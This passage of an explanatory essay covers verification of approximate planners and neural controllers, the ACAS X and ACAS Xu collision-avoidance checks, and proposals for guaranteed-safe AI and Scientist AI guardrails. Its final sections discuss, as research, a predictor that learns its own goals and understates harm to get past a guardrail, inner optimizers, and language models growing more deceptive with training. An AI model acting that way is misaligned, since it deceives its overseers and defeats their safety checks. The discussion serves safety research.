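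The proof doesn't cover the software that builds the MDP from the engineer's description or the code that reads the files, so a mistake in either would give a correct certificate for the wrong model.

In robust planning, too, checking a policy is easier than finding one. Suilen and Pérez prove that computing a fixed policy's worst-case value over a rectangular uncertainty set takes polynomial time for any discount factor. An auditor can therefore check a policy's worst case over such a set efficiently, however the developer found the policy.

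### How wrong is the value function?

A learned value function V̂ can be checked in a similar way if the model is known. The Bellman residual is the amount by which V̂ changes when we apply Bellman's equation once. Let r be the largest residual in any state and D the largest difference between V̂ and the optimal value function. One application moves V̂ by at most r, and it leaves a result that is within γD of the optimum. Therefore

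D ≤ r + γD, so D ≤ r/(1 − γ).

Suppose a network estimates the value of a working robot as 70 and correctly gives a broken robot 0. Bellman's equation turns the 70 into 0.8 + 0.98901 × 70 = 70.031. The residual is 0.031, so the error is at most 3.1. The auditor can calculate this bound without knowing the optimal value. The true error is 2.8.

The calculation also bounds the policy's loss. In general, a policy that is greedy for V̂ loses at most 2r/(1 − γ), or 6.1 here. The auditor can get a tighter bound because the update raised the estimate. Repeating the update for the greedy policy can only raise the estimate further, so that policy is worth at least 70. No policy is worth more than 73.1, so the loss is at most 3.1. The actual loss is zero, because the greedy action, Slow, is optimal.

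The residual is much less informative as a measure of accuracy. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a fixed policy whose largest residual is r, the largest value error lies between r/(1 + γ) and r/(1 − γ). With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, most of the error cancels when we compare one state with the next, so the residual is much smaller than random errors of the same size would produce.

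The bound also fails if the auditor computes the residual from a log instead of a model. Suppose the log contains only a step from a dock into a corridor, with no reward, and nothing afterwards. Values of 99 for the dock and 100 for the corridor satisfy Bellman's equation exactly, since 0.99 × 100 = 99, even if both places are really worth 0. Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in standard benchmarks. Networks trained to minimize the residual had smaller residuals but larger value errors than networks trained by an iterative method, even with a million steps of data from the policy being evaluated.

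### Certificates for neural controllers

A controller with a continuous state, such as a position or speed, has infinitely many states to check. Control engineers deal with this by looking for a Lyapunov function C, a kind of energy that must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing as the controller moves the system.

In the steering problem without bumps, the best controller multiplies the robot's distance from the center by 0.397 at each step. If C(x) = x², each step multiplies C by 0.158. This one-line calculation proves, without simulation, that all three conditions hold and that the robot returns to the center from any starting position.

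For most nonlinear systems, there is no general method for finding such a function, so researchers train a neural network to represent it. Training can make the conditions hold at sampled points, but the proof requires them to hold at every point in a region. A learner therefore trains a candidate function, a verifier searches the whole region for violations, and any it finds become training data for the next round. The loop ends when the verifier proves that there are no violations.

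*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) simplifies verification by using the structure of ReLU networks. These networks divide the state space into regions with flat sides, and within each region C is a plane. A plane over such a region reaches its lowest point at a corner, so the verifier only has to check that C is positive at the corners. C also has a constant slope within each region, so only the system's dynamics complicate the check that it decreases. The verifier splits the region into smaller pieces until it can prove the condition or find a violation.

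In one example with two state variables and eight neurons, a candidate Lyapunov function had 16 regions and failed in ten of them. The system is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. Yarbrough and colleagues report that their program lists the regions over 150 times faster than competing tools, but they also prove that verification is co-NP-complete. One bad point rules out a candidate, but every known method of proving that no bad point exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

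Some verifiers also exclude a small neighborhood of the target, because the decrease in C there is too small to check numerically. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does this. Under further conditions, its proof can show that the system ends up close to the target, but not that it converges to it.

If the system is random, C can't decrease every time, but it can decrease on average. Such a function is a supermartingale. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use one to bound the probability of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe state. Their certificate must meet four conditions:

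- C is never negative.
- C is at most 1 wherever the system can start.
- C is at least β in every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches the goal or an unsafe state, C decreases on average.

The system then reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β, because the average of C starts at 1 or less and never rises. If runs became unsafe with probability p, they alone would contribute at least pβ to the average, so p can't exceed 1/β.

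For the robot's trip, let C be 1 while it drives, 0 after delivery and 9.9 if it breaks. While the robot drives, the average value of C after one step is 0.99 × 1 + 0.001 × 9.9 = 0.9999, just below its current value of 1. The robot therefore delivers safely with probability at least 1 − 1/9.9, or about 89.9 percent. The true probability is 90 percent. Dividing C by 9.9 gives a valid fixed-point certificate, because the two methods use the same argument.

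Kong and colleagues divide the state space into cells and compute guaranteed bounds on the network within each cell. The training loss adds up the worst possible violations, so if it reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. They can also train the controller and certificate together, which steers the controller toward behavior they can certify.

The computation required grows quickly with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten slices produces 100,000 cells for five variables and 10 billion for ten. The method refines only the cells that need it, but its practical limit was still five variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up verification with graphics processors but acknowledges that verification can still become intractable as variables are added. For comparison, a single camera image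 contains thousands of numbers.

For larger systems, Kong and colleagues check random samples instead of cells, which worked with at least ten variables. This gives a weaker guarantee. With high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space, where there is no guarantee. That part has low probability under the sampling distribution, but the controller may still visit it often.

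### Safe but far from optimal

None of these certificates involves the optimal policy, which supports an argument for putting the approximation in the policy. On this argument, policy error would only reduce performance, because a badly trained controller may fail the check, or pass it and perform poorly, but can't pass it and violate the certified property in the model.

The steering problem shows how much performance a certified controller can lose. With a gain of 0.2 instead of 0.703, each step multiplies the distance by 0.9, so C = x² still decreases and the proof holds. But with bumps, the average cost is 5.5 instead of 1.8.

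The weaker controller also tolerates less model error. It becomes unstable if the true value of a is above 1.2, whereas the optimal controller remains stable up to 1.7. Both have a valid certificate for a = 1.1, so an auditor who checks a certificate for only one model can miss the smaller safety margin. To detect it, the auditor would have to ask for a certificate that covers a range of models.

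The argument also depends on which property the developer chose. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, verified a cruise control system that must not hit the car ahead. They note that a controller that always increased the distance would satisfy this property. On a real highway, a car that keeps slowing down creates a danger that the property doesn't cover. Poor performance may also be more than an inconvenience in some tasks, such as when a robot delivers medicine.

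### Evidence for the model

All these calculations take the model as given. For example, in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for a widely used verification tool, the user supplies the system's dynamics as a program, along with the controller and the Lyapunov function. If an engineer wrongly assumes that Fast is as safe as Slow, even a perfect checker will confirm the solver's inflated value for the always-Fast policy.

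Evidence for the model has to come from observing the world, often through a held-out test, which compares the model's predictions with records not used to build it. The robot's model predicts about eight breakdowns in 8,000 Slow steps. If the model is right, 16 or more would occur less than 1 percent of the time, so 16 would be strong evidence against it. Eight wouldn't prove the model right, because the true breakdown probability could still be almost twice what the model assumes. The test also provides no evidence about Fast, because it covers only Slow steps. Random games in the chess variant had a similar limit, since they rarely tested the missing tie-break.

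For rare accidents, the best possible test result is often zero accidents, and the 3/N rule for test games applies to that result too. After 1,500 independent steps without a breakdown, the 95 percent upper limit on the breakdown probability per step is about 0.002, because 0.998^1500 is about 5 percent. The earlier figure of 1,840 trials for the same limit comes from a two-sided interval, which uses half of the 5 percent for the lower limit.

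A limit of 0.002 per step allows an 18 percent chance of a breakdown within 100 steps. Showing that this chance is at most 1 percent takes about 30,000 steps without a breakdown. A safe robot may also fail the test. If Slow's true breakdown probability is 0.001, the robot has a 22 percent chance of completing 1,500 steps without a breakdown. An auditor who allows for up to one breakdown could establish the 0.002 limit with about 2,370 steps, but must fix the plan before the test begins.

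Like the intervals computed from a log, these limits hold only if the steps are independent and conditions stay the same.

### Testing the policy without a model

An auditor can also test the finished policy directly, without using the model. Each complete run counts as one trial, recorded as either having an accident or not. If 300 independent runs of 100 steps each contain no accidents, then with 95 percent confidence, the chance of an accident per run is at most about 1 percent.

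This method works for any policy, including a neural network that nobody understands. It tests the states that the policy visits, so the auditor doesn't need to know the visit frequencies in advance. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent and resemble those in deployment.

But the result applies only to the tested policy, conditions and run length. It gives no upper limit on the risk of a 1,000-step run, because a battery might start to fail after step 500. Under a model in which every step has the same risk, the same 30,000 steps would limit the breakdown probability to 0.0001 per step, or about 10 percent over 1,000 steps. The developer can also use the model to apply this evidence to a new policy that takes Slow steps in a different order. Without a model, the developer has to repeat the test after every update that might change the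 policy's behavior.

Direct testing is limited mainly by the number of runs it needs. To show that accidents happen in fewer than one run in a million, the auditor needs about three million runs without an accident. Fulton and Platzer, citing a RAND study of self-driving cars, call testing alone intractable for systems that operate in open environments. Direct testing is practical for moderate risks and short, repeatable tasks, but rarely for the small risks that matter most when an accident is catastrophic.

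### Watching for a wrong model

Tests before deployment can't detect later changes, so some systems keep comparing the model with the world as they run. Fulton and Platzer call their version justified speculative control. It starts with a model and a proof that permits several safe actions in each situation, and a learning agent chooses among them. After each step, a model monitor checks whether what happened was possible under the model. If so, a controller monitor limits the next choice to the verified actions. Otherwise, the proof no longer applies, and the agent may try any action.

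They prove that the agent stays safe even while learning, as long as the model is accurate for every state and action. To test the method, they trained two agents to follow another car, one with the monitors and one without. In a second experiment, they made the model wrong by shifting the distance between the cars by two units in 5 percent of steps. The table shows the results from 12,848 starting positions after 100,000 training steps.

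| Agent | Crashed | Fell behind | Kept a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Unmonitored, same environment | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Monitored, with shifts | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Unmonitored, with shifts | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitored agent avoided crashes but usually lost the other car, so its behavior was far from optimal. The unmonitored agent crashed from 82 percent of the starting positions even without shifts. It had evidently not learned the task, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of monitoring. The monitored agent crashed more often as the disturbances increased, and at the highest setting it crashed from 41 positions. Rewarding it for returning to situations that the model covers reduced that number to 34.

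With a model monitor, as with stopping at a failed prediction, the delivery robot's first warning may be a breakdown. Monitoring the conditions behind the guarantee would be better. Suppose each step in the robot's model independently has a one in ten chance of being wet, and an alarm sounds if at least seven of the last 20 steps were wet. In winter, when half the steps are wet, the alarm has a 94 percent chance of sounding after 20 steps. But the robot has a 9.5 percent chance of breaking during those 20 steps.

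Often the monitor can't observe the true state. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) consider an aircraft about to land while vehicles cross the runway. Its cameras locate the vehicles imprecisely. Their monitor learns a model with an interval for each transition probability. It then uses the observations so far to compute the highest near-term risk of an accident under any model within the intervals. If the true model lies within the intervals, this estimate is never lower than the best estimate possible from those observations.

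To use data efficiently, the method computes the lowest and highest risk for sample sequences of observations. Where the two are far apart, it collects more data from similar situations. In a test where one robot tracks another, a monitor that used single estimated probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, while the interval monitor almost never did. Two methods that predicted risk directly from data, without a model, were less accurate with the same number of samples. The interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 0.003 for simple regression, which is still fast enough for many uses.

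The method did less well on large models. With 10,760 states, every monitor Skurka and colleagues tried was far from the ideal one, and with 21,520 states the experiment didn't finish within 12 hours. The method also relies on engineers to choose the right state variables. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of these variables in a version of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor underestimated the risk in some cases, and the proof that it converges to the ideal monitor no longer applied.

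## What happened when an aircraft system used both approaches?

Large transport aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand over several decades. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reported that nobody knew the reasons for some of these rules any more, and that a fix in one part of the code could have unexpected effects in another. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore developed a family of successor systems called ACAS X.

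The development of ACAS X involved both kinds of approximation. Engineers first modeled the airspace as a simplified MDP and solved it. For the version that steers unmanned aircraft, researchers then approximated the solution with neural networks. Other researchers checked both the solution and the networks against models of how aircraft move.

### Solving a simplified sky

The designers wanted to prevent near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The MDP's state includes the aircraft's relative position, their speeds and the previous advisory. The actions are advisories such as "do not climb". The MDP penalizes near collisions heavily and alerts lightly, so the optimal policy accepts a little collision risk in exchange for fewer alerts.

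Dynamic programming applies Bellman's equation to a grid of states and stores a score for every advisory at each grid point. In flight, the system looks up the scores for the current state, interpolates between grid points, and issues the advisory with the best score. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected that engineers could justify the model with flight data, but warned that engineers might not be able to read the resulting logic, so regulators would need confidence in the method that produced it.

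The table is an accurate solution to the model, so most of the approximation is in the model itself. The model replaces continuous motion with a grid, and its probabilities for each maneuver are guesses. Early versions also assumed that pilots respond to every alert in the same predictable way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, point out that safety can suffer when real pilots respond differently.

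Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) relaxed several of these assumptions in a second version, described in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*. They added sensor noise, uncertain pilot responses, a third dimension, and advisories that the system can strengthen or reverse. They chose not to guard against every possible maneuver of the other aircraft, because this can cause so many alerts that pilots may ignore the system or swerve into a third aircraft.

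The designers knew that inaccuracies in the model could make the deployed system vulnerable, as *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) warns. To test this, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos kept the logic fixed while they changed the parameters of the simulated airspace, then kept the airspace fixed while they changed the logic. They also tested the logic in a model with a different structure, varied the sensor noise, and tried a robust form of dynamic programming. In millions of encounters from a detailed airspace model, the optimized logic had fewer near collisions than TCAS and alerted less often.

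### Checking the table against a different model

These tests used simulations, which cover only a sample of encounters. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, instead compared the table with a separate model in which aircraft move continuously. In this model, the other aircraft (the intruder) keeps a constant velocity, and the pilot follows each advisory within a set delay and with at least a minimum acceleration. The team identified the positions from which each advisory prevents every near collision, and proved the result with a theorem prover.

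They then checked a development version of ACAS X, run 13, at all 648 billion grid points. The check took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. A grid point counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and another available advisory met it.

The first condition required an advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. About 15 billion of the 196 billion grid points with no earlier alert, or 8 percent, were counterexamples. In many of these cases, the full system avoided the collision by changing its advice later. A second condition therefore allowed one later correction. Depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, this left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, less than half a percent of the points checked.

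In one example, the intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, and the aircraft are closing at 200 feet per second. The pilot is climbing at 33 feet per second while the intruder descends at 25. If both keep these rates, the pilot's aircraft is 560 feet above the intruder when they pass 20 seconds later. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at the minimum acceleration, the aircraft gains only about 68 feet. The intruder is by then 100 feet above the pilot's starting altitude, so the two pass about 32 feet apart.

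A later advisory could still prevent this collision. The original advice may be sensible in the planner's model, because real aircraft in a steep climb or descent often level off. The ACAS X team had found the same behavior independently in simulations and was already changing it.

The counts don't measure how dangerous the system was, because a bizarre encounter counts as much as a common one, and the safety conditions are conservative enough that some counterexamples are harmless. Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a test rather than a verification, because it covers only the grid points and assumes perfect sensors. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer later criticized existing analyses for severely restricting how the intruder can maneuver (*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, 2021).

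Even so, the comparison revealed problems that a check against the planner's own MDP could have missed. Such a check relies on the same simplifications as the MDP, as Jeannin and colleagues note about an earlier study that used one.

### Fitting the table into a drone

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its table for turns originally took hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers removed grid points where the scores changed smoothly, which made the table 180 times smaller. It still held five scores for each of 120 million states, which took more than 2 gigabytes, and certified aircraft computers have little memory.

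In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network has about 600,000 parameters and takes up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. Training took four days.

The main difficulty was that the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can change the advice, as it did with the delivery robot's Q-values. Training therefore penalized errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. The network matched the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time with an ordinary squared-error penalty, but 90 to 94 percent of the time with the new one. Its first choice differed from the table's in about 2 percent of all states, including those where no turn is needed.

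The next table compares the two over 1.5 million simulated encounters, weighted by how likely each one is.

| Share of encounters with | Score table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A near collision | 0.0155% | 0.0127% |
| An alert | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| A reversed advisory | 0.74% | 0.69% |

The network did better than the table it was copying. Julian and colleagues suggest this is because the network gives smooth scores between grid points, while the table uses the score at the nearest one. In one simulated encounter, the aircraft using the network turned slightly earlier and passed in front of the intruder, while the aircraft using the table changed direction too late to avoid it. They caution that the encounters were mostly near misses, so the network might not alert less often than the table in ordinary traffic.

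A later version split the work among 45 smaller networks with about the same total size. These networks became a popular benchmark for verification research. They are research prototypes based on an early version of ACAS Xu, so flaws in them aren't evidence of flaws in the deployed system.

### One answer or a whole flight

Most researchers who used the benchmark studied open-loop properties, which concern a single output of a network. For example, the network should advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A closed-loop property concerns the whole encounter, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. A network can pass every open-loop test and still let the aircraft collide, such as by alternating between left and right turns that are each reasonable alone.

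Open-loop checks can be very fast. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) rounded every input to the nearest point on a grid, so the network could receive only 860,672 different inputs. Running the network on all of them took less than a second. For the larger of the paper's two networks, a tool that analyzes the network's internal calculations needed 171 seconds to check one property. Rounding in effect turns the network back into a table that the computer recalculates instead of storing.

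*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) included some of the aircraft's motion in the check. It tested networks for VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system loosely based on an early ACAS X prototype, against the safety condition that allows a later correction. The study divided the problem into 42,032 small searches, and in 3,957 of them the verifier found an unsafe advisory where a safe one was available.

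### Proving that no collision is reachable

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, presented a method for verifying the full closed loop. It divides the possible states into small cells and starts with all those where an encounter can begin. For each cell, a verification tool lists every advisory the network might give anywhere inside it. The method then calculates which cells the aircraft could reach one second later and repeats from there. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no near collision, none can occur under the assumed motion.

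The method deliberately counts too many cells as reachable. A successful proof therefore holds for the actual network, but a failed one may be a false alarm.

They first applied it to a new set of VerticalCAS networks, which gave the same advice as the table in 94.9 percent of states. The analysis took about 5.5 hours of processor time and proved the networks safe against an intruder in level flight. The proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but it failed at 6.

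A three-second delay in the pilot's response also invalidated the proof. If the intruder is just above, the network advises a descent, but the pilot may still be following an earlier advisory to climb. Once the aircraft has climbed past the intruder, the network advises a climb instead. These reversals can continue until the two aircraft collide. A simple rule that blocks a second reversal restored the proof.

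HorizontalCAS, a similar system for turns, was harder to verify. With the speeds fixed at 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder, the analysis took 227 hours of processor time. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet if both aircraft flew exactly as expected, but the proof failed when their turn rates varied slightly. Networks trained with a lower penalty for alerts remained provably safe with variations of 0.2 degrees per second, but they alerted more often. The method couldn't prove safety with position errors of 5 percent, or when the intruder was as fast as the aircraft.

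The proofs had to assume more predictable flight than the planner did, because a proof fails if any collision is possible, while the planner can accept a small chance of one in exchange for fewer alerts. In the planner's model for HorizontalCAS, for example, the intruder may turn by up to one degree per second.

### Working backward from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the 45 prototype networks were safe in a closed loop. They made assumptions that favored the networks: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

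Their method starts from the near collisions, which they divided into about 1.27 million small sets of states. For each set, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on rounded versions of those earlier states and keeps only the states where the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision. It repeats these steps until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin. In the second case, it has found a complete path to a collision, which the researchers replay with the original networks and unrounded inputs.

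The method usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. In one counterexample, the aircraft is slow and the intruder is fast. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft can't get out of the way in time. In another, more worrying one, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turns it back.

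Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which the networks were safe. They proved that the system with rounded inputs was safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It doesn't automatically extend to the original networks, whose inputs aren't rounded. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision when using the original networks too.

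Random simulations would probably have missed some of these collisions. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 near collisions on average. In 150 million such encounters, no collision involved an aircraft faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882. When the aircraft began at different altitudes, 1.5 million encounters contained only 0.07 near collisions on average.

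*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) later turned the problem into a series of increasingly difficult benchmarks. In its broadest set of random encounters, near collisions were roughly 50 to 75 times more common when the intruder kept turning than when it flew straight. Sheikhi and Bak judged that the tools of the time couldn't verify the original networks for the full range of positions, speeds and headings.

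### Which approximation caused the collisions?

Bak and Tran didn't run the original table in the encounters where they found collisions, so their experiments don't establish that the neural networks were to blame. When the slow aircraft fails to escape, the network turns it as soon as it can, and the proposed remedies are a longer range or an additional "do not turn" advisory, so a perfect copy of the table might have failed in the same way.

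Another collision looks more like a problem with the network. Seconds before the collision, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of a scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

Running the table and the networks from the same starting positions would help separate the two errors. If both lead to collisions, the cause is probably in the model, the costs or the set of available advisories. If only the networks do, the compression is the likely cause. But outsiders couldn't make this comparison, because the developers told Jia and Rinard that regulations prevented sharing the training data. Jia and Rinard had to train their own networks on tables from an adapted version of HorizontalCAS. To make the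 comparison, an auditor would need access to the original table as well as the finished networks.

These checks were possible because it takes only a few numbers to describe an encounter between two aircraft. One more variable with 40 possible values would have extended the eight-day check by Jeannin and colleagues to almost a year.

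## Where do proposals for advanced AI put the error?

An AI system that manages a hospital's supplies or runs laboratory experiments must deal with far too many variables for the kind of grid used in the aircraft checks, and many of those variables describe people. Several research proposals would still give such systems a guarantee that an outsider can check. They differ in which approximation they accept and how they would limit the resulting error.

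### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components: a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the model. The verifier may supply a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure. The definition doesn't restrict how developers build the system, so it can be a neural network that nobody understands.

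The framework therefore tolerates policy error and relies mostly on the model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies their levels to the delivery robot.

| Level | World model | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | A network trained on past trips |
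| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Machine-written theories of breakdowns that developers compare with the engineers' own |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The table of breakdown probabilities, after engineers have checked every entry |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics | A model of motor and floor derived from mechanics |
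| 5 | None, because the rule must hold in every possible world | "The controller never outputs Fast" |

A similar scale for verifiers runs from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for a person to read. Strong guarantees require at least level 8, where the tester can calculate how much of the system's possible behavior a finite test did not cover.

Bounds at these levels may be loose, but Dalrymple has argued that this would make a system fail to qualify rather than fail dangerously. Suppose a company accepts at most a 20 percent chance that its warehouse robot breaks down within 100 steps. Under Always Slow, the true chance is 9.5 percent, but a crude verifier can only prove that it is below 40 percent. The company can't use the robot until someone proves a bound of 20 percent or less.

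That argument covers slack in the verifier's calculation but not errors in the model. If Fast is no riskier than Slow in the model, a robot that always travels Fast also qualifies.

To reduce this danger, the framework requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people by listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case. This avoids needing an accurate model of human behavior, which they say would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

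The drawback of such a guarantee is caution, as the designers of ACAS X recognized. A robot that must be safe whatever the nearest worker does may have to stop whenever someone walks past.

### Many theories instead of one model

Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has since proposed Scientist AI, a design that doesn't commit to a single model (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). It would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals. Developers could also use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

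Its world model generates theories that explain the data and weights each one by

weight of a theory ∝ prior × probability of the data under the theory.

A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with its length in bits, which favors simpler theories. A second component, the inference machine, is a neural network trained to answer questions as if it had averaged the predictions of all the theories. The design has two approximations, one in the set of theories and one in the network.

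Bengio and colleagues separate theories from inference because they expect theories to be much simpler than the inferences drawn from them. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. The equations of physics are also short, but using them to predict a molecule's properties can be intractable. If this holds generally, a modest amount of real data could identify the right theories, which could then generate unlimited synthetic data to train the inference network.

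Both examples favor the claim. People invented the rules of Go, so nobody had to infer them from data. The results on representation complexity show that some worlds have simple models and complicated policies, but the reverse also occurs.

Limited computing power also blurs the separation. To weight a theory, the system must calculate how probable the theory makes the data, which is itself an inference. Bengio and colleagues explain that for a large molecule, the system couldn't evaluate the equations of quantum physics accurately enough to measure how well they fit the data. It would give more weight to a chemical theory that needs less computation but holds only within a certain domain. Solver error then becomes model error, and an auditor who reads the leading theory also needs to know where it stops being valid.

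### Do false treasures disappear?

Bengio and colleagues use the term "false treasures" for rewards that a planner finds in an overconfident model but that don't exist in reality. This is model exploitation, and they expect a proper average over theories to prevent it.

Suppose the delivery robot's engineer knows Slow's risk but has two theories about Fast, with breakdown probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 per step. The log contains 100 Fast steps and no breakdowns. This record has a probability of 90 percent under the first theory and 37 percent under the second. With equal priors, the theories' posterior weights are 71 percent and 29 percent.

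| Prediction for always Fast | Value | Breakdown within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting theory only | 91.0 | 9.5% |
| Average over both theories | 79.3 | 25.0% |
| Truth, if the second theory is right | 50.3 | 63.4% |

Averaging shrinks the treasure but doesn't remove it. Always Slow is worth 72.8, so a planner that maximizes the average value still picks Fast. A guardrail that limits breakdowns to 20 percent would block that choice.

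But whether the guardrail works depends on the prior. "Fast is as risky as Slow" is a shorter theory than one that needs a separate number for Fast. If the shorter theory saves five bits, its prior is 32 times as high. The average chance of a breakdown then falls to 10.2 percent, and the guardrail lets the robot travel Fast. A robust planner that kept both theories in its uncertainty set would plan for a 63.4 percent chance of a breakdown, regardless of the prior.

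Bengio and colleagues' short-term plan is closer to robust planning. They would fine-tune an existing language model to propose hypotheses about what could go wrong, then estimate bounds on the worst outcomes of a request.

### What more computing can fix

The network's training objective has a single best solution, the exact average over theories. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that more computing power makes its answers more accurate and more trustworthy. They contrast this with experiments in which language models became more deceptive as developers trained them with more computing power.

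Their argument has caveats. A question with contradictory conditions has no defined answer for the network to approach. The search for theories can also miss a good one. Bengio and colleagues compare it to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where a surveyor can't be sure of having found them all without standing on every spot. They would give the system every theory human scientists have proposed, so that it at least doesn't overlook a known one.

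Errors in the details of a theory that the system has found are smaller and easier to handle. Confidence intervals can estimate their size, and the guardrail can use a stricter limit when the interval is wide. But an interval based on the theories found so far may not account for a theory that the search missed.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy after a finite amount of computation. Value iteration converges too, but standard tools can stop it far from the right answer. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have so far used these inference methods only for short theories in specific domains, and that nobody has shown how to scale them up.

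Even perfect inference is limited by the theories and data it uses. With the log of 100 Fast steps and equal priors, the exact answer is 25.0 percent, although the true chance may be 63.4 percent. More computing can't close that gap, but more evidence about Fast could.

### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

The network might also learn goals of its own and understate harm in order to pursue them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unlikely. The paper was published in July 2026 by LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio, and its argument relies on two design rules.

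Under the first rule, developers would rewrite most of the training text as a record of who said what, so the network learns from "a blogger claimed that the bridge is safe" instead of "the bridge is safe". The network then has to estimate whether the claim is true, which reduces its incentive to imitate the people who wrote the text. The second rule, consequence invariance, forbids any training signal that depends on what happens after people use the predictions, so training can't reward the network for changing the world through its predictions.

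The central theorem groups all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random, and let C be the largest factor by which training can raise that share. Then at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If one random predictor in a billion were dangerous, and training raised this share at most a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. These figures are illustrative, and the argument depends on the actual values of C and R.

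Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that need many coordinated wrong answers, or very large errors, to get past the guardrail. A random network would hardly ever produce these errors. They expect C to be small because consequence invariance removes any direct signal favoring dangerous predictors.

The argument depends on the value of C. Training is meant to find networks that are extremely rare among random ones, so the rarity of dangerous networks gives little assurance that training will avoid them. The argument requires the narrower claim that, among predictors with about the same loss, training doesn't strongly favor the dangerous ones. This claim would fail if some property made networks both dangerous and easy for training to reach.

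One objection is that training may accidentally create an inner optimizer, a process within the network that pursues its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimizer would have to produce the same rare pattern of coordinated errors as any other cause would. They acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into its written explanations.

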